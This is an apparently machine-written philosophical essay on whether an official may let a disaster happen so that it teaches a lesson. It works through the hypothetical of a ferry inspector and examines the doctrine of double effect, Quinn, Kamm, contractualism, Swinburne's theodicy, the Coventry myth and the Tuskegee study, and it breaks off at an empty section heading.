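Foot notes that whether a positive duty is strict or a matter of charity makes a difference. A parent who lets a child starve can be guilty of murder, while a stranger who gives nothing to famine relief is not. Some philosophers build this distinction into the definition of letting die. Persson and Savulescu quote Judith Jarvis Thomson's condition that a person lets someone die only if she was at liberty to act as she did. By that test, a mother who doesn't feed her baby kills it, and an inspector who had a duty to sign the order kills the passengers. McMahan, Persson and Savulescu would say that the mother lets her baby die, but they would agree that she acts wrongly.

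An inspector's duty is easy to explain because she accepted the job. Other people have also changed what they do because she holds it. The passengers have not hired a surveyor, the harbour master assumes that somebody has checked the hull, and a more conscientious candidate is working elsewhere. By keeping the post without doing the work, she takes away help the passengers might otherwise have had, which is a little like switching off a pump they were relying on.

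A regulator might answer that the job includes protecting the passengers on the large ferries too. That is true, and it justifies many hard choices. If there are three surveyors for 40 ships, the head of the department may send them to the biggest ships first, knowing that a small one might sink unexamined, because time spent on one ship is not available for another. But once a surveyor has found the fault and the form is on the desk, acting on it takes no surveyors away from the other ships.

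Duties of this kind don't always depend on consent. McMahan describes a couple in a remote place where adoption is impossible, who have kept an unwanted baby alive only because they fear punishment. After a year, they realise that nobody would know if they abandoned the child. Most people think they must go on caring for the child, although they never agreed to, and that their duty is stronger than it would be towards a child they found in the woods.

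The shipyard that built the ferries may never have promised to look after them either, but it created the danger. In a similar case that philosophers have discussed, someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim before he drinks in the afternoon. Keeping quiet would let the poisoning become a killing, though it would not be a second poisoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna thinks that if the poisoner must choose between warning the victim and saving five other people from drowning, she should warn the victim. Ordinarily, saving the five would come first. The shipyard meant no harm, so its duty may be somewhat weaker, but it has much less excuse than a stranger for keeping quiet to save a greater number.

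The yard also built the large ferries, which complicates the case, because it may kill more people through its own work if the fleet keeps sailing. Foot says that the driver of a runaway tram, who will kill either five people or one, should steer towards the one. But unlike the driver, who can't stop the tram, the yard can try to prevent all the deaths by writing to the operator and every passenger about all the ships on the same afternoon.

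A stranger has a weaker duty to prevent the accident, but probably still has one. Someone on the pier who sees the crack should shout a warning, because it is easy to do. An engineer abroad who reads about the fault might reasonably assume that the local authorities know about it. Someone who could not have prevented the accident, and only uses it afterwards to argue for safer ships, did not allow it to happen.

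### The Coventry story

The most famous example of a leader who let people die for a greater good is probably false. German bombers attacked Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940 and killed more than 500 people. According to the story, Winston Churchill knew about the raid beforehand from decoded German messages but did nothing to protect the city, because defending it might have revealed to the Germans that the British were reading their Enigma cipher.

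McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to F. W. Winterbotham, a former RAF officer whose 1974 book first revealed the codebreaking to the public. Winterbotham wrote from memory that the name Coventry had appeared in a decoded message at three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid, and that he had telephoned it to one of Churchill's private secretaries. Strange History (2015) describes how a book by Anthony Cave Brown turned the claim into accepted fact in 1975, and how N. E. Evans challenged it in a 1976 article.

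Historians now generally reject the story that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect the secret of British codebreaking. The International Churchill Society (2013) explains that messages decoded on 12 November showed that a big raid code-named Moonlight Sonata was coming, but contained no clue to the target. On the afternoon of the raid, Churchill was on his way to the country when he opened a despatch predicting an attack on London, and he went back there to wait for it. The story has lasted all the same. *History detective*, in The Week, reports hearing it from people at the top of the intelligence establishment, but concludes that it is untrue.

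The story is still useful as a hypothetical. Suppose Churchill had known the target, and that evacuating Coventry would have led the Germans to change their cipher. By not evacuating the city, he would have been allowing harm that the Germans were doing. He could also have said that he had a duty to the people of Coventry but that other people had a rival claim. Using the secret to save Coventry might have left him without it when convoys and other cities needed protection later, which resembles Foot's case of the scarce drug. If keeping the secret would have saved many more lives, Foot's reasoning could permit him to keep it, though he would first have had to look for a way to protect both Coventry and the secret. Later in the war, the Allies often acted on decoded messages without revealing the secret by sending a reconnaissance aircraft over an enemy convoy they had already located, so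 that the enemy would blame the aircraft.

In this imagined case, the deaths serve no purpose. If the bombers had got lost in cloud, the secret would have been just as safe, and Churchill would have been delighted. The inspector, however, gains nothing if the small ferry reaches port.

Foot describes a man who is about to give food to a starving beggar but decides not to, because medical researchers need bodies. He does not start the sequence that kills the beggar, and nobody else needs the food. In 1967 Foot suggested that people would see this as a breach of the duty not to injure, although the man only allows the death. In *Killing and Letting Die* she called the example a serious difficulty for her view, and concluded that someone who deliberately aims at such a harm can't justify himself by pointing out that he did not start it.

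## Using the victims as a means to the lesson

The doctrine of double effect is one explanation of why it is wrong to let Foot's beggar starve so that researchers can have his body. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the 13th century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life. In its usual modern form, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, which has four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must intend only the good effect. The bad effect must not produce the good one. And the reason for permitting the bad effect must be serious enough.

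The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. One destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby. The other bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. The same number of people die, but only the second pilot needs their deaths for his plan to work. Catholic teaching absolutely forbids what he does. Others hold, more cautiously, that harming people as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect.

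An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against treating a harm as a side effect just because the agent regrets it and has a good ultimate aim. The inspector may grieve for the 20 passengers and want only to save lives, but if her plan depends on their drowning, their deaths are still a means.

### Two groups of doctors

Most examples of double effect involve people who cause harm, while the inspector only allows it. Quinn shows that the distinction between means and side effects matters in both kinds of case. He imagines a new, life-threatening disease that doctors lack the resources to investigate and treat properly. In Direction of Resources, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In Guinea Pig, they leave the stubborn cases untreated to learn more about the disease, and reasonably expect this to do as much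 good in the long run. In both cases, the untreated patients do not know about the decision and have not agreed to it.

Neither group of doctors gives anyone the disease, and both let patients die for a greater good. Yet the doctors in Guinea Pig seem to treat their patients worse. If a charity arrived with enough medicine for the stubborn cases, the doctors in Direction of Resources would be delighted, as would the doctor in Foot's case of the scarce drug. It would set back the doctors in Guinea Pig, who would have nobody left to observe.

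Quinn uses such cases to revise the doctrine. In what he calls direct agency, a person deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement will further her purpose, and that involvement at least partly causes the harm to them. In indirect agency, either she has no such role in mind for them, or that role doesn't contribute to the harm. He thinks direct agency is harder to justify because someone who harms people in this way treats them as if they were "then and there for his purposes". A large enough benefit might still justify it. But when serving another person's goal would mean sacrificing their lives, bodies or freedom, people should normally serve it only voluntarily.

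Quinn also distinguishes two kinds of direct agency. In opportunistic agency, a person benefits from the victims' presence, as the doctors in Guinea Pig do. In eliminative agency, the person removes an obstacle that the victim presents, as in Quinn's example of a surgeon who crushes a fetus's skull during labour because the woman will otherwise die. Quinn considers opportunistic agency harder to justify. If the operator's lobbyist were on the small ferry, and the inspector let it sail because the minister would ground the fleet once the lobbyist was dead, that would be eliminative, because the inspector would be just as well off if he had never been born. Letting it sail for the sake of the lesson is opportunistic, because she gains something she could not have had without the passengers.

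### What the lesson needs

Whether the inspector is using the passengers depends on whether the minister would be persuaded by the deaths, the sinking itself, or the proof that the hull was faulty. One test is to imagine that the ferry sinks but all 20 passengers swim ashore, and ask whether the plan would still work.

If proof of the fault would persuade the minister, the plan would work even if nobody drowned. But then premise 4, that nothing less harmful would work as well, is false, because the inspector could get that proof by cutting open the hull in port.

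Suppose instead that the minister would act only if a ferry sank in service. Again, the plan would work even if everybody swam ashore, and the inspector could honestly say she would be overjoyed if they did. Any deaths would be a side effect, like those near the munitions factory. She would still have to keep the harm as small as she could. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people who foresee such harm must accept some risk or give up some of the benefit to reduce it. At the least, she should have rescue boats waiting, even if a successful rescue would make the sinking less shocking. If she had no boats ready, it would be hard to believe that her plan didn't depend on people dying.

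Now suppose that the minister would act only if people died. If all 20 swam ashore, he would call it a lucky escape, as people often do after a near miss, and the plan would fail. In that case, the deaths are a means of making him act. This is usually what people have in mind when they say that only a disaster will make governments act, since they have already seen warnings and near misses fail. This creates a difficulty for them, because better evidence for premise 4 also makes it clearer that their plan would use the people who die.

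Teller's argument for using the atomic bomb in combat has the same problem. If an explosion over an empty desert could have taught the public that the next war would be fatal, teaching that lesson was no reason to bomb a city instead. If only an attack on a city could have taught it, the inhabitants would have died partly to educate people elsewhere.

Asking about the swimmers has another advantage. Experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people are more likely to describe a result as intentional if they disapprove of it. Readers may therefore feel sure that the inspector intends the deaths because they already think she is acting wrongly. People don't have to judge the minister before answering whether she would act if everyone survived.

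### The problem of closeness

The inspector could answer that even in the worst version of her plan, she needs only for the minister to believe that 20 people have drowned, not for anyone to die. The plan would still work if the passengers swam to a deserted island and nobody found them until the fleet was in dock. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett similarly argued that the pilot who bombs civilians needs them only to seem dead until the war is over.

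Hardly anyone thinks this excuses the pilot. Foot gives a similar example, in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave and the people behind him can escape rising floodwater only by blowing him out with dynamite. She writes that it would be ridiculous for them to claim they intended to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death. She suggests that a harm very close to what people aim at should count as part of their aim. But she admits it is hard to say how close it must be, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still have no clear answer.

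Quinn tries to avoid the problem with a definition that doesn't require us to decide whether the inspector strictly intends the deaths. On his definition, this is direct agency because she wants 20 people to be aboard when the ferry sinks, so that their presence will move the minister, and they die as a result.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that Quinn still has to say how closely the harm must be connected to what is useful to the agent, a question he hoped to avoid. In one of their examples, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he tricks Sam into driving to a coffeehouse, foreseeing that one of the drunk drivers racing in the area will kill him. Jack needs Sam only to be out of the room, so the death looks like a side effect. But on Quinn's definition this is direct agency, because Jack gets what he wants by involving Sam in something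 that kills him. Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from the very thing that is useful to Jack, which is Sam's absence rather than his drive. The same reply would also excuse the pilot, who needs the civilians only to seem dead.

They also doubt that direct agency is always harder to justify. In another of their examples, a bomb in a library is about to destroy some valuable books. Someone could send Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry it away, and it would kill her on the way. Or he could carry it to the table where she is working and run. Only the first plan uses her, but the second seems just as bad, and both show a lack of respect for her.

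This example is less damaging than it looks. No number of books could justify killing Mary by either method, so it can't show which method would need more justification. If the bomb threatened five people instead, the two plans would no longer seem equally bad. Moving the bomb from five people to one resembles steering Foot's runaway tram, which many people accept. Tricking Mary into carrying it doesn't resemble that case. Still, Fischer and his co-authors are right that people can be badly wronged without being used. An inspector who leaves the order unsigned because she wants to go to lunch isn't using the passengers, but no one would judge her less harshly for that reason.

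Quinn's revision also misses some cases it should cover. He holds that direct agency is specially objectionable only if the victim has some independent right, such as a right to be helped. The passengers have a right to the inspector's help, since protecting them is her job. But McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a passer-by who could save an accident victim by giving first aid, but would run a one-in-10,000 risk of catching a fatal disease. McMahan thinks she may refuse because of the risk. In his other version, she is willing to take the risk until she notices the victim's donor card and remembers that two friends need transplants. She calls an ambulance instead, so that the victim will live just long enough for doctors to use his organs.

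McMahan finds this specially objectionable even if the victim had no right to the agent's help. He therefore extends the doctrine to any agent who intends to involve someone in her plans in a way she believes will seriously harm him, unless something such as his consent removes the objection. On this view, an engineer who could warn the port only at serious risk to himself may keep quiet because of the risk, but not because he wants the minister to learn from the sinking.

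### Acting because a disaster will teach

The philosopher Frances Kamm distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect from acting because the effect will occur. She calls the principle based on this distinction the doctrine of triple effect. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) discusses at length one of her examples, in which hosts want to have fun but would not give a party if they had to clean up alone. They foresee that their guests will feel indebted and help. They give the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

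If this is right, asking what would happen if everyone swam ashore doesn't settle what a person intends. The hosts would call off the party if their guests wouldn't feel indebted, so their plan depends on an effect they don't intend. Could the inspector likewise say that she leaves the order unsigned because the sinking will teach the minister, but not in order that anyone drown?

Kamm developed her distinction to address a puzzle from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track that loops back to them. One person is standing on the loop. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will kill that person, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. Thomson thought it permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley, although the plan seems to need the collision. Kamm argues that the bystander turns it to stop it from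 hitting the five from the front. This creates a new danger that it will hit them from behind, which the collision happens to remove. Liao objects that nobody would care about saving people from a trolley in front if it was going to hit them from behind anyway. The bystander aims to keep the five alive, and the plan achieves this through the collision.

Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, shares this doubt but thinks the distinction works in a theological case. God allowed Adam and Eve to exercise free will, knowing that they might sin. The likelihood of sin was an objection to allowing it, and the great goods that would come of the sin answered that objection. For Pruss, the distinction works here because free will was worth allowing for its own sake. The inspector, by contrast, would have no reason to let the ferry sail if the minister were not going to learn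 anything, so the lesson is her whole purpose rather than an answer to an objection.

A minister might have a better claim to this defence. Suppose an island depends on the small ferry for food and medicine, so he wants it to keep running. He hears about the fault and hesitates, then reflects that a sinking would at least lead to safer ships. He lets the ferry sail partly because of what a disaster would teach, but he already had a separate reason, which was to supply the island. Kamm would ask what else he is prepared to do. Someone who intends a harm will generally look for ways to bring it about, and can't consistently try to prevent it. If the minister sends a lifeboat to follow the ferry, he probably isn't aiming at deaths.

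Liao doubts that passing such tests shows much. In one of his examples, a man at a party asks an enemy to pass him a tray. The enemy knows that it contains nuts to which the man is fatally allergic, but the man doesn't, and the enemy passes it. The enemy had not been looking for a way to kill the man and would not try again if the man left the nuts alone, but he clearly intends to kill him. Leaving an order unsigned is even easier than passing a tray, so someone who does so could also intend the resulting deaths without being willing to do anything more to cause them.

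Liao also questions whether the distinction matters morally. He imagines a woman who invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant because she enjoys his company, but who would not go unless she expected him to insist on paying. She isn't dining with him in order to get his money, but she is still taking advantage of him. The minister takes advantage of the passengers in a similar way, since he counts the good their deaths would do as a reason to let them sail. His conduct is better than the inspector's because the islanders need the ferry, but that need has to justify the risk without counting the lesson.

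### Whether intentions matter

Thomson and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon deny that intentions affect what people may do in this way. As Holton explains their criticism, someone deciding whether an action is permissible should consider the action and its consequences, not her own intentions. Thomson imagines a doctor wondering whether he may give a dying patient a fatal dose of a painkiller. It would be strange to tell him that the answer depends on whether he would do it to end the pain or to end the patient's life. He would do better to ask how much pain the patient is in and what she wants.

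In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon separates two uses of a moral principle. People can use it beforehand to guide what they do, or afterwards to judge how someone made a decision. Intentions matter to the later judgement, and he thinks the difference is easy to overlook. Pomona College's course notes on his view, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), use the example of a person who saves a life to spite an enemy. That person ought to have a better motive, but should still save the life. Similarly, an inspector who signs the detention order only to annoy the operator still does the right thing.

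The choice between two piers also supports Scanlon. Suppose two inspectors each have time to reach only one pier, and both go to the large ferry. One goes because more people are aboard, and the other because she wants the small ferry to sink. If it is right for the first to go, it can't be wrong for the second, since hundreds of people would die if she stayed away. In a defence of double effect, Moschella reports the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff's more general view that the usual pairs of examples differ in more than the agent's intention, and that once everything else is the same, people no longer see a difference in what is permissible.

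Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, makes a similar objection to Quinn's explanation. Suppose the surgeon who could save five patients with one person's organs spares that person only because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague is watching. His decision depends on seeing patients as there for his use, so if acting from that attitude made an act wrong, it would be wrong for him to spare the person. Reibetanz concludes that the attitude may be a good test of someone's character, but not of whether an action is wrong.

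None of this helps an inspector who has time to reach both piers. Even if her intentions don't matter, she needs a reason that justifies leaving 20 people to drown, and her only one is the lesson. Scanlon can deny that the lesson justifies it, but he would then have to explain why saving hundreds of people through a lesson isn't a good enough reason when saving hundreds at the other pier is. The most natural explanation is that the lesson comes from the deaths of the 20 and the rescue at the other pier does not. This is very close to Quinn's view, except that it concerns where the benefit comes from rather than what the inspector intends.

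Defenders of double effect can put their doctrine in similar terms. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that the objection misunderstands the role of intentions in the doctrine, and draws on the distinction between a type of act and a particular instance of it. One way to develop this is to ask whether anyone in the same circumstances could justify the act by a benefit that does not depend on the harm. When there is time to reach only one pier, anyone could justify going to the large ferry, so even the inspector with the ugly motive may go. But no such benefit could justify leaving the order unsigned when there is time to sign it.

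Scanlon also complains that the doctrine would tell a badly motivated person not to do something he is obliged to do. This version seems to answer that complaint, which *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* disputes on different grounds. This version also keeps what is most convincing in Quinn's pair of cases. The doctors in Direction of Resources can point to the patients they cured, even if some of the doctors secretly enjoyed watching the other patients die, whereas the doctors in Guinea Pig can point only to what they learned from patients they had left untreated.

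### The Tuskegee study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study the effects of untreated syphilis on Black men in Macon County, Alabama, with help from the Tuskegee Institute. The usual count is 399 men with the disease and 201 without it, although Time put the number of untreated men at 425. Most were poor and had little schooling. The doctors told them that they had "bad blood" and never told them that they had syphilis or were part of a study. In return for taking part, the men received free meals, rides to the hospital and help with burial costs.

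When the study began, doctors treated syphilis with long courses of arsenic and other toxic metals, which helped some patients. The men received too little of this to cure them. During the Second World War, the Service asked the local draft board to excuse its subjects from the treatment that the army required. By about 1947 penicillin was the standard treatment and could cure the disease in days or weeks, but the Service kept it from the men for another 25 years. The study ended in 1972, after a former employee, Peter Buxtun, took the story to a journalist. Estimates of how many men the disease killed range from 28 to more than 100. Some of their wives also caught it, and some of their children were born with it.

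The Tuskegee study closely resembles Guinea Pig, but its doctors had less excuse. Although they did not infect the men, they would lose a subject whenever someone cured one. They could not claim a shortage once penicillin was plentiful, and what they learned was unlikely to save many lives. A Norwegian doctor had already published a study of untreated patients in Oslo, and investigators who later examined the Tuskegee study found no written protocol and doubtful statistics. Appealing to lives saved would therefore not have justified the study even if nobody objected to using people. But few people who condemn the study do so because its results were poor, and the men would have had a serious complaint even if it had led to a cure.

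The same agency went further in Guatemala in the 1940s. According to Science-Based Medicine, its researchers deliberately infected prisoners with syphilis, by recruiting prostitutes who had tested positive to visit them, to find out whether penicillin could prevent infection. These researchers caused the harm, whereas the doctors in Alabama allowed it. But they did treat the prisoners, though not always successfully. It is hard to say which study was worse, and having infected nobody would be a weak defense for the doctors in Alabama.

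The outcry over Tuskegee led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, and stricter federal rules on consent and independent review followed. The campaigners who cited the men's suffering to argue for these rules were not using the men in Quinn's sense. They resemble an inspector who tried to stop the ferry, failed, and then showed the minister photographs of the wreck.

### Why randomised trials are different

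Doctors who run a randomised trial also leave some patients without the new treatment to learn from the results. They decide by chance who receives it, and the other patients receive an existing treatment or a placebo. In a 1986 trial of the AIDS drug AZT, 19 patients on the placebo died, compared with one on the drug. Those 19 deaths were the strongest evidence that the drug worked, so it can look as if the researchers used the patients who died.

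One important difference is consent. The patients in such a trial know that they are in an experiment, that they may get the placebo, and that they can leave. McMahan lists consent among the things that can cancel the usual moral significance of intending to involve someone in a harmful plan. Consent isn't a perfect safeguard, since a dying patient who can get a promising drug only by joining a trial may feel he has little choice. The men at Tuskegee could not consent to the study because they didn't know it existed, and the same is true of the ferry passengers.

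Another difference is equipoise, or real uncertainty about which arm of the trial is better for the patients. Before the trial, nobody knew whether AZT would help people with AIDS more than it harmed them, so patients on the placebo were not giving up a treatment their doctors knew to be better. Individual doctors often have a hunch, but the ethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that equipoise depends on whether experts as a group disagree.

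A comparison group doesn't make an experiment acceptable unless the researchers are in equipoise, meaning they are unsure which group will fare better. In 1966 the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher drew attention to a typhoid study in which doctors withheld an effective drug, chloramphenicol, from 157 of 408 charity patients, and 36 of the 157 died. The inspector isn't in equipoise either. She may be unsure how the minister will respond to a sinking, but she has no doubt that the passengers would be safer on the pier.

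Researchers can lose equipoise during a trial as the results come in. They therefore adopt stopping rules, which set out beforehand what results would end the trial early. An independent committee examines the figures at intervals, while the patients and their doctors don't know who is getting which treatment. The committee usually demands very strong evidence at the early checks, because repeated checks make a large difference more likely to appear by chance. The AZT trial ended early under such supervision, and the researchers then offered the drug to the patients on the placebo.

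The Tuskegee study should have ended when penicillin became available, if not before, but a panel of doctors reviewed it in 1969 and let it continue. If only deaths would persuade the minister, the inspector could not adopt a useful stopping rule, because she would have no result until it was too late to help the passengers.

### Who may be asked to bear the risk

In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), Hans Jonas asked who should bear the risks of medical research. He worried that an experiment can turn a person into a passive thing, a mere sample on which others act for a result that has nothing to do with him. This troubled him more than the use of people as means, since people serve one another's purposes all the time in ordinary work. He thought a signed consent form does not solve this problem, and that the subject should understand the purpose of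 the research and make it his own.

Jonas thought that researchers should look for volunteers first among themselves, because they understand the aim, care about it most and are best able to refuse. They should then turn to other people who are educated and free enough to make a real choice. The poor, the ignorant and the captive should come last, although they are often the easiest to recruit. He would ask sick people to take part only in research on their own disease.

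The Public Health Service recruited in almost the reverse order, and the inspector would too, since the passengers know the least about the fault. By Jonas's standard, if anyone is to sail on the small ferry for the sake of the lesson, it should be the inspector first, then any colleagues who share her fears about the fleet. If she would not go herself, she should at least wonder whether the lesson is worth 20 lives.

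Jonas also regarded medical progress as optional. He thought our descendants have a right to an unplundered planet but no right to new miracle cures, so researchers should accept slower progress rather than misuse people to speed it up. This argument has less force against someone trying to avert a disaster. Jonas gave more weight to averting disasters than to producing benefits, and he accepted that extraordinary danger can excuse extraordinary measures, as when a state conscripts soldiers in wartime. But a state conscripts people by law and tells them they have to serve. The inspector would have to keep her purpose from the passengers, because they would get off the ferry if they knew.

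## Consent, authority and very large stakes

If the inspector told the 20 passengers her plan on the pier, they would refuse to sail. They might have agreed to it a year earlier, before they knew which ferry they would be on. If people would agree beforehand to a policy of letting an instructive disaster happen because it made each of them safer, those harmed by the disaster might have less reason to complain.

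### Agreeing before anyone knows who will drown

Suppose 100,000 people use the ferries, and each is equally likely to be on any given ship. On the earlier figures, 100 people are expected to die if the inspector stops the small ferry, so each person's risk of dying is 100 in 100,000. If she lets it sink, each person's risk is 20 in 100,000 from the small ferry and 60 in 100,000 from the large ones, which makes 80 in total, or 90 with backlash. Both totals are below 100, so a passenger who cared only about her own survival would have reason to agree that the inspector should let the small ferry sink.

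Contractualist philosophers take this kind of agreement seriously. In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. A contractualist compares one person's objection with another's instead of adding objections up, so a thousand people's headaches can't outweigh one person's death. Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and social risk* that when an action is risky, the objections that count are the ones people have beforehand, given their own chances of benefit and harm. Philosophers call this view ex ante contractualism.

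In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save them all but leave every child with a limp. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection, and would otherwise fail. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick thinks the government may choose it because it gives every child a better prospect. If officials knew which children it would fail, those children would have an overwhelming objection.

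The 20 passengers may well be in that position. Suppose they live on an island that only the small ferry serves, and never use the large ones. If the inspector stops the ferry, they are safe. If she doesn't, they drown, and the risk to each of the other 99,980 people falls by about 40 in 100,000. Adding up the gains still gives a net saving of 20 lives, but a contractualist compares a certain death with a small improvement in one other person's chances, and the islanders' objection is much stronger. Many real passengers would fall in between. Someone who uses the large ferries as often as everyone else, but the small one more than twice as often, is safer if the inspector stops the small one. With backlash, using it one and a half times as often is enough.

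Timing is also a problem, even when people share the risk equally. They might agree to the policy in January, but the inspector has to act in June, when 20 particular people are walking up the gangway. Frick considers a similar scheme, in which a government picks people at random for lethal medical experiments that make everybody else safer. Everyone might stand to gain from the scheme beforehand, but to carry it out, someone has to experiment on a particular person who by then has nothing to gain. Frick argues that officials must be able to justify each step of a policy when they take it. They can often do this for a big construction project, even though they know that accidents will probably kill a few workers, because they never have to leave a particular worker to die, whereas the inspector does have to leave particular people to die.

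Much then depends on what she knows and when. If she had to decide the night before, when nobody had bought a ticket, Frick's view might permit her to let the ferry sail, although just as many people would drown. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that such views give moral weight to irrelevant facts about who people are. But James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, points out that if we go by what actually happens, and the eventual victims can always object, it is hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates. If only prospects count, contractualism is hard to tell apart from adding up costs and benefits. Suikkanen would count both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they had to live with, so the drowned passengers would still have a very serious objection, even if they had once stood to gain.

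Agreement might also not be enough, because of how the benefit comes about. *Trolley problem and aggression* discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Guido Pincione, who compares governments to a bystander at the runaway trolley because they also face dangers they did not create. On his view, the bystander may turn the trolley if, beforehand, turning it is in the interest of everyone it might hit, but the lesser harm must also come about in the right way, for instance as a result of the greater good. With 100,000 people sharing the risk equally, the inspector could meet the first condition, but she would still fail the second because in her plan the harm causes the good.

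In any case, nobody has asked the passengers whether they consent to the sinking. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and "they would have agreed" is a weak justification to offer the bereaved. To ask all 100,000 passengers, the inspector would have to explain that the large ferries had a fault with a one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 people. Once they knew that, they could stay off those ferries or demand that the minister ground the fleet, so they would probably not need the sinking as a warning.

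### A policy nobody could announce

Kant proposed that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could not survive being made public. Suppose the inspector's department announces that it will normally stop dangerous ships, but may let one sail if the minister would learn something from the wreck. Passengers could no longer rely on a safety certificate, and some would take the coast road instead. If 20,000 did so, and the death rate by road was one per 1,000 higher than by ferry, the 20 extra deaths would cancel the whole net saving of lives. Engineers might also stop reporting faults if the department could choose not to act on them.

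The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. But if the department kept the policy secret, it couldn't defend it by saying that passengers had consented, because people can't agree to a policy they have never heard of.

This objection doesn't apply to every policy of letting people die. Hospitals can publish triage rules that may leave the most badly injured patients untreated after a major accident, and people still go to hospital. They can see that the doctors are trying to save as many patients as they can, and that nobody wants the untreated ones to die.

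### Swinburne's argument about God

Parents make decisions for small children without their consent. If authority can sometimes replace agreement, perhaps some people have enough of it to let a disaster happen for the sake of the lesson. The most fully developed argument of this kind concerns God. Swinburne (1998), in *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, tries to explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow natural evils, meaning harms such as disease and earthquakes that people do not bring about deliberately or through negligence. The part of his argument that concerns learning runs roughly as follows:

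1. It is very good for people to have a serious choice between helping and harming, and to choose whether to find out how to do either.
2. To choose seriously, they need well-founded beliefs about the effects of their actions.
3. The best-founded beliefs of this kind come from observing similar causes produce similar effects, including painful and fatal ones.
4. God could not give people such knowledge in another way without losing some of the good in premise 1.
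5. God has the right to allow some people to suffer for the sake of this good.

Swinburne argues that God may allow natural evils if the good is also large enough to outweigh the suffering. One of his examples is rabies. Because people have seen it kill, they can choose to keep infected animals out of a country, or carelessly let them in. Another is asbestosis, which researchers could trace to blue asbestos through the records of people who died about thirty years after being near it. In an earlier version of the argument, quoted in *Problem of evil*, Swinburne accepted that there would have to be "victims of the system".

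Stump (1983) objected in *Knowledge, Freedom, and the Problem of Evil* that people do not have to learn about harm from experience, because God could give them the knowledge directly. According to Oxford University Press's summary for students, *Knowledge, Freedom, and the Problem of Evil Essay Questions*, she also does not think the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the suffering.

Swinburne later conceded part of this. God could perhaps, he accepts, make people simply find themselves believing that lighting hydrogen causes an explosion, or that pulling a sail in further has a 30% chance of capsizing the boat. But he thinks these beliefs would be more like hunches than knowledge, and that people would lose the chance to learn from experience and to decide for themselves what to investigate. If God instead answered questions aloud, people would know that a perfectly good being was watching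 everything they did, and Swinburne argues that this would leave them no real choice between good and bad. He therefore now claims that people need natural evils to have very well-founded knowledge of the effects of their actions and the freedom to seek it, rather than to know anything about those effects at all.

Stump's objection counts more against the inspector than against God. The inspector already knows what the fault does and has told the minister in writing, without depriving him of any freedom. She might use Swinburne's point that doubt lets people evade a moral choice, as smokers could while the link with cancer was uncertain. A wreck would leave the minister less room for doubt. But on Swinburne's account, learning from suffering is valuable partly because people can use the knowledge to prevent more of it. The inspector can estimate the danger because other ships with this fault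 have sunk. If she leaves the order unsigned, she fails to use what people learned from those deaths.

### What authority permits

Swinburne does not think that anyone may make one stranger suffer for the good of another. He thinks parents have a limited right to make their children suffer for the good of others, because parents have given their children so much. For example, they may send a child to a local school where she will be somewhat unhappy, for the sake of relations in the neighbourhood. Swinburne believes God's rights are far greater, because God gives people their existence and everything else they have. But God must still give each person a life that is good on balance, if necessary by compensating them after death, and there are limits to how much he may let anyone suffer. Swinburne also thinks that God has more right to allow others to do harm than to cause it himself.

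*Swinburne's response to the problem of evil*, a set of teaching notes, mentions two differences between God and a doctor who harms one patient to benefit others. God has an authority that the doctor lacks, and could not have asked people before creating them what kind of world they would prefer. The inspector is like the doctor, because she did not give the passengers their lives and she can walk down the pier and ask them what they would prefer. Swinburne says that a carer's right to decide for others shrinks as they become able to decide for themselves. He allows the state some limited rights over its citizens because of what it provides, but no department can compensate passengers who have drowned.

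In *Is God (almost) a consequentialist?*, the philosopher David McNaughton rejects the argument even for God. He accepts that God has all the authority anyone could have, but holds that some ways of harming people for a good end are wrong whoever does them. He adds that carers normally have extra duties to those in their care, including a duty to protect them from others. A state may conscript soldiers because it has to defend everyone's rights against attack, but that does not mean it may violate those rights to provide benefits when there is no such threat. This seems right about the inspector, since a power to protect passengers can hardly include a special right to let them drown.

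McNaughton thinks nobody may inflict a horrendous evil on an innocent person to make a good situation even better, which is what he believes Swinburne's God does. But he allows that it might be right to torture an innocent person to prevent a nuclear war. This exception suits the inspector better than God, because an official who lets a smaller disaster happen is also trying to avert something terrible. If the larger disaster is terrible enough, she may not need any special authority.

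### Thresholds and lesser evils

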